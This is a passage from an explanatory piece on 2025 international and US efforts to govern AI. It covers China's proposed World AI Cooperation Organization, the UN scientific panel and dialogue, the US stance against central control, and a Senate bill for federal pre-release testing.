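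China has been more willing than the United States to support an international body. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The organization's stated aims are cooperation and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, so it would not do the work proposed for the Atomic Development Authority. A government that is behind in AI has an interest in wider access, but the proposal gives little indication of whether Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres.

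In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel can assess evidence and governments can discuss it at the dialogue, but neither body has the power to inspect or restrict anything. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

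Congress has focused on American companies. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit it to a federal testing programme before release. Congress has not passed it. Such a law could give American inspectors experience that a treaty would later need, but Washington would learn nothing from it about Chinese laboratories.
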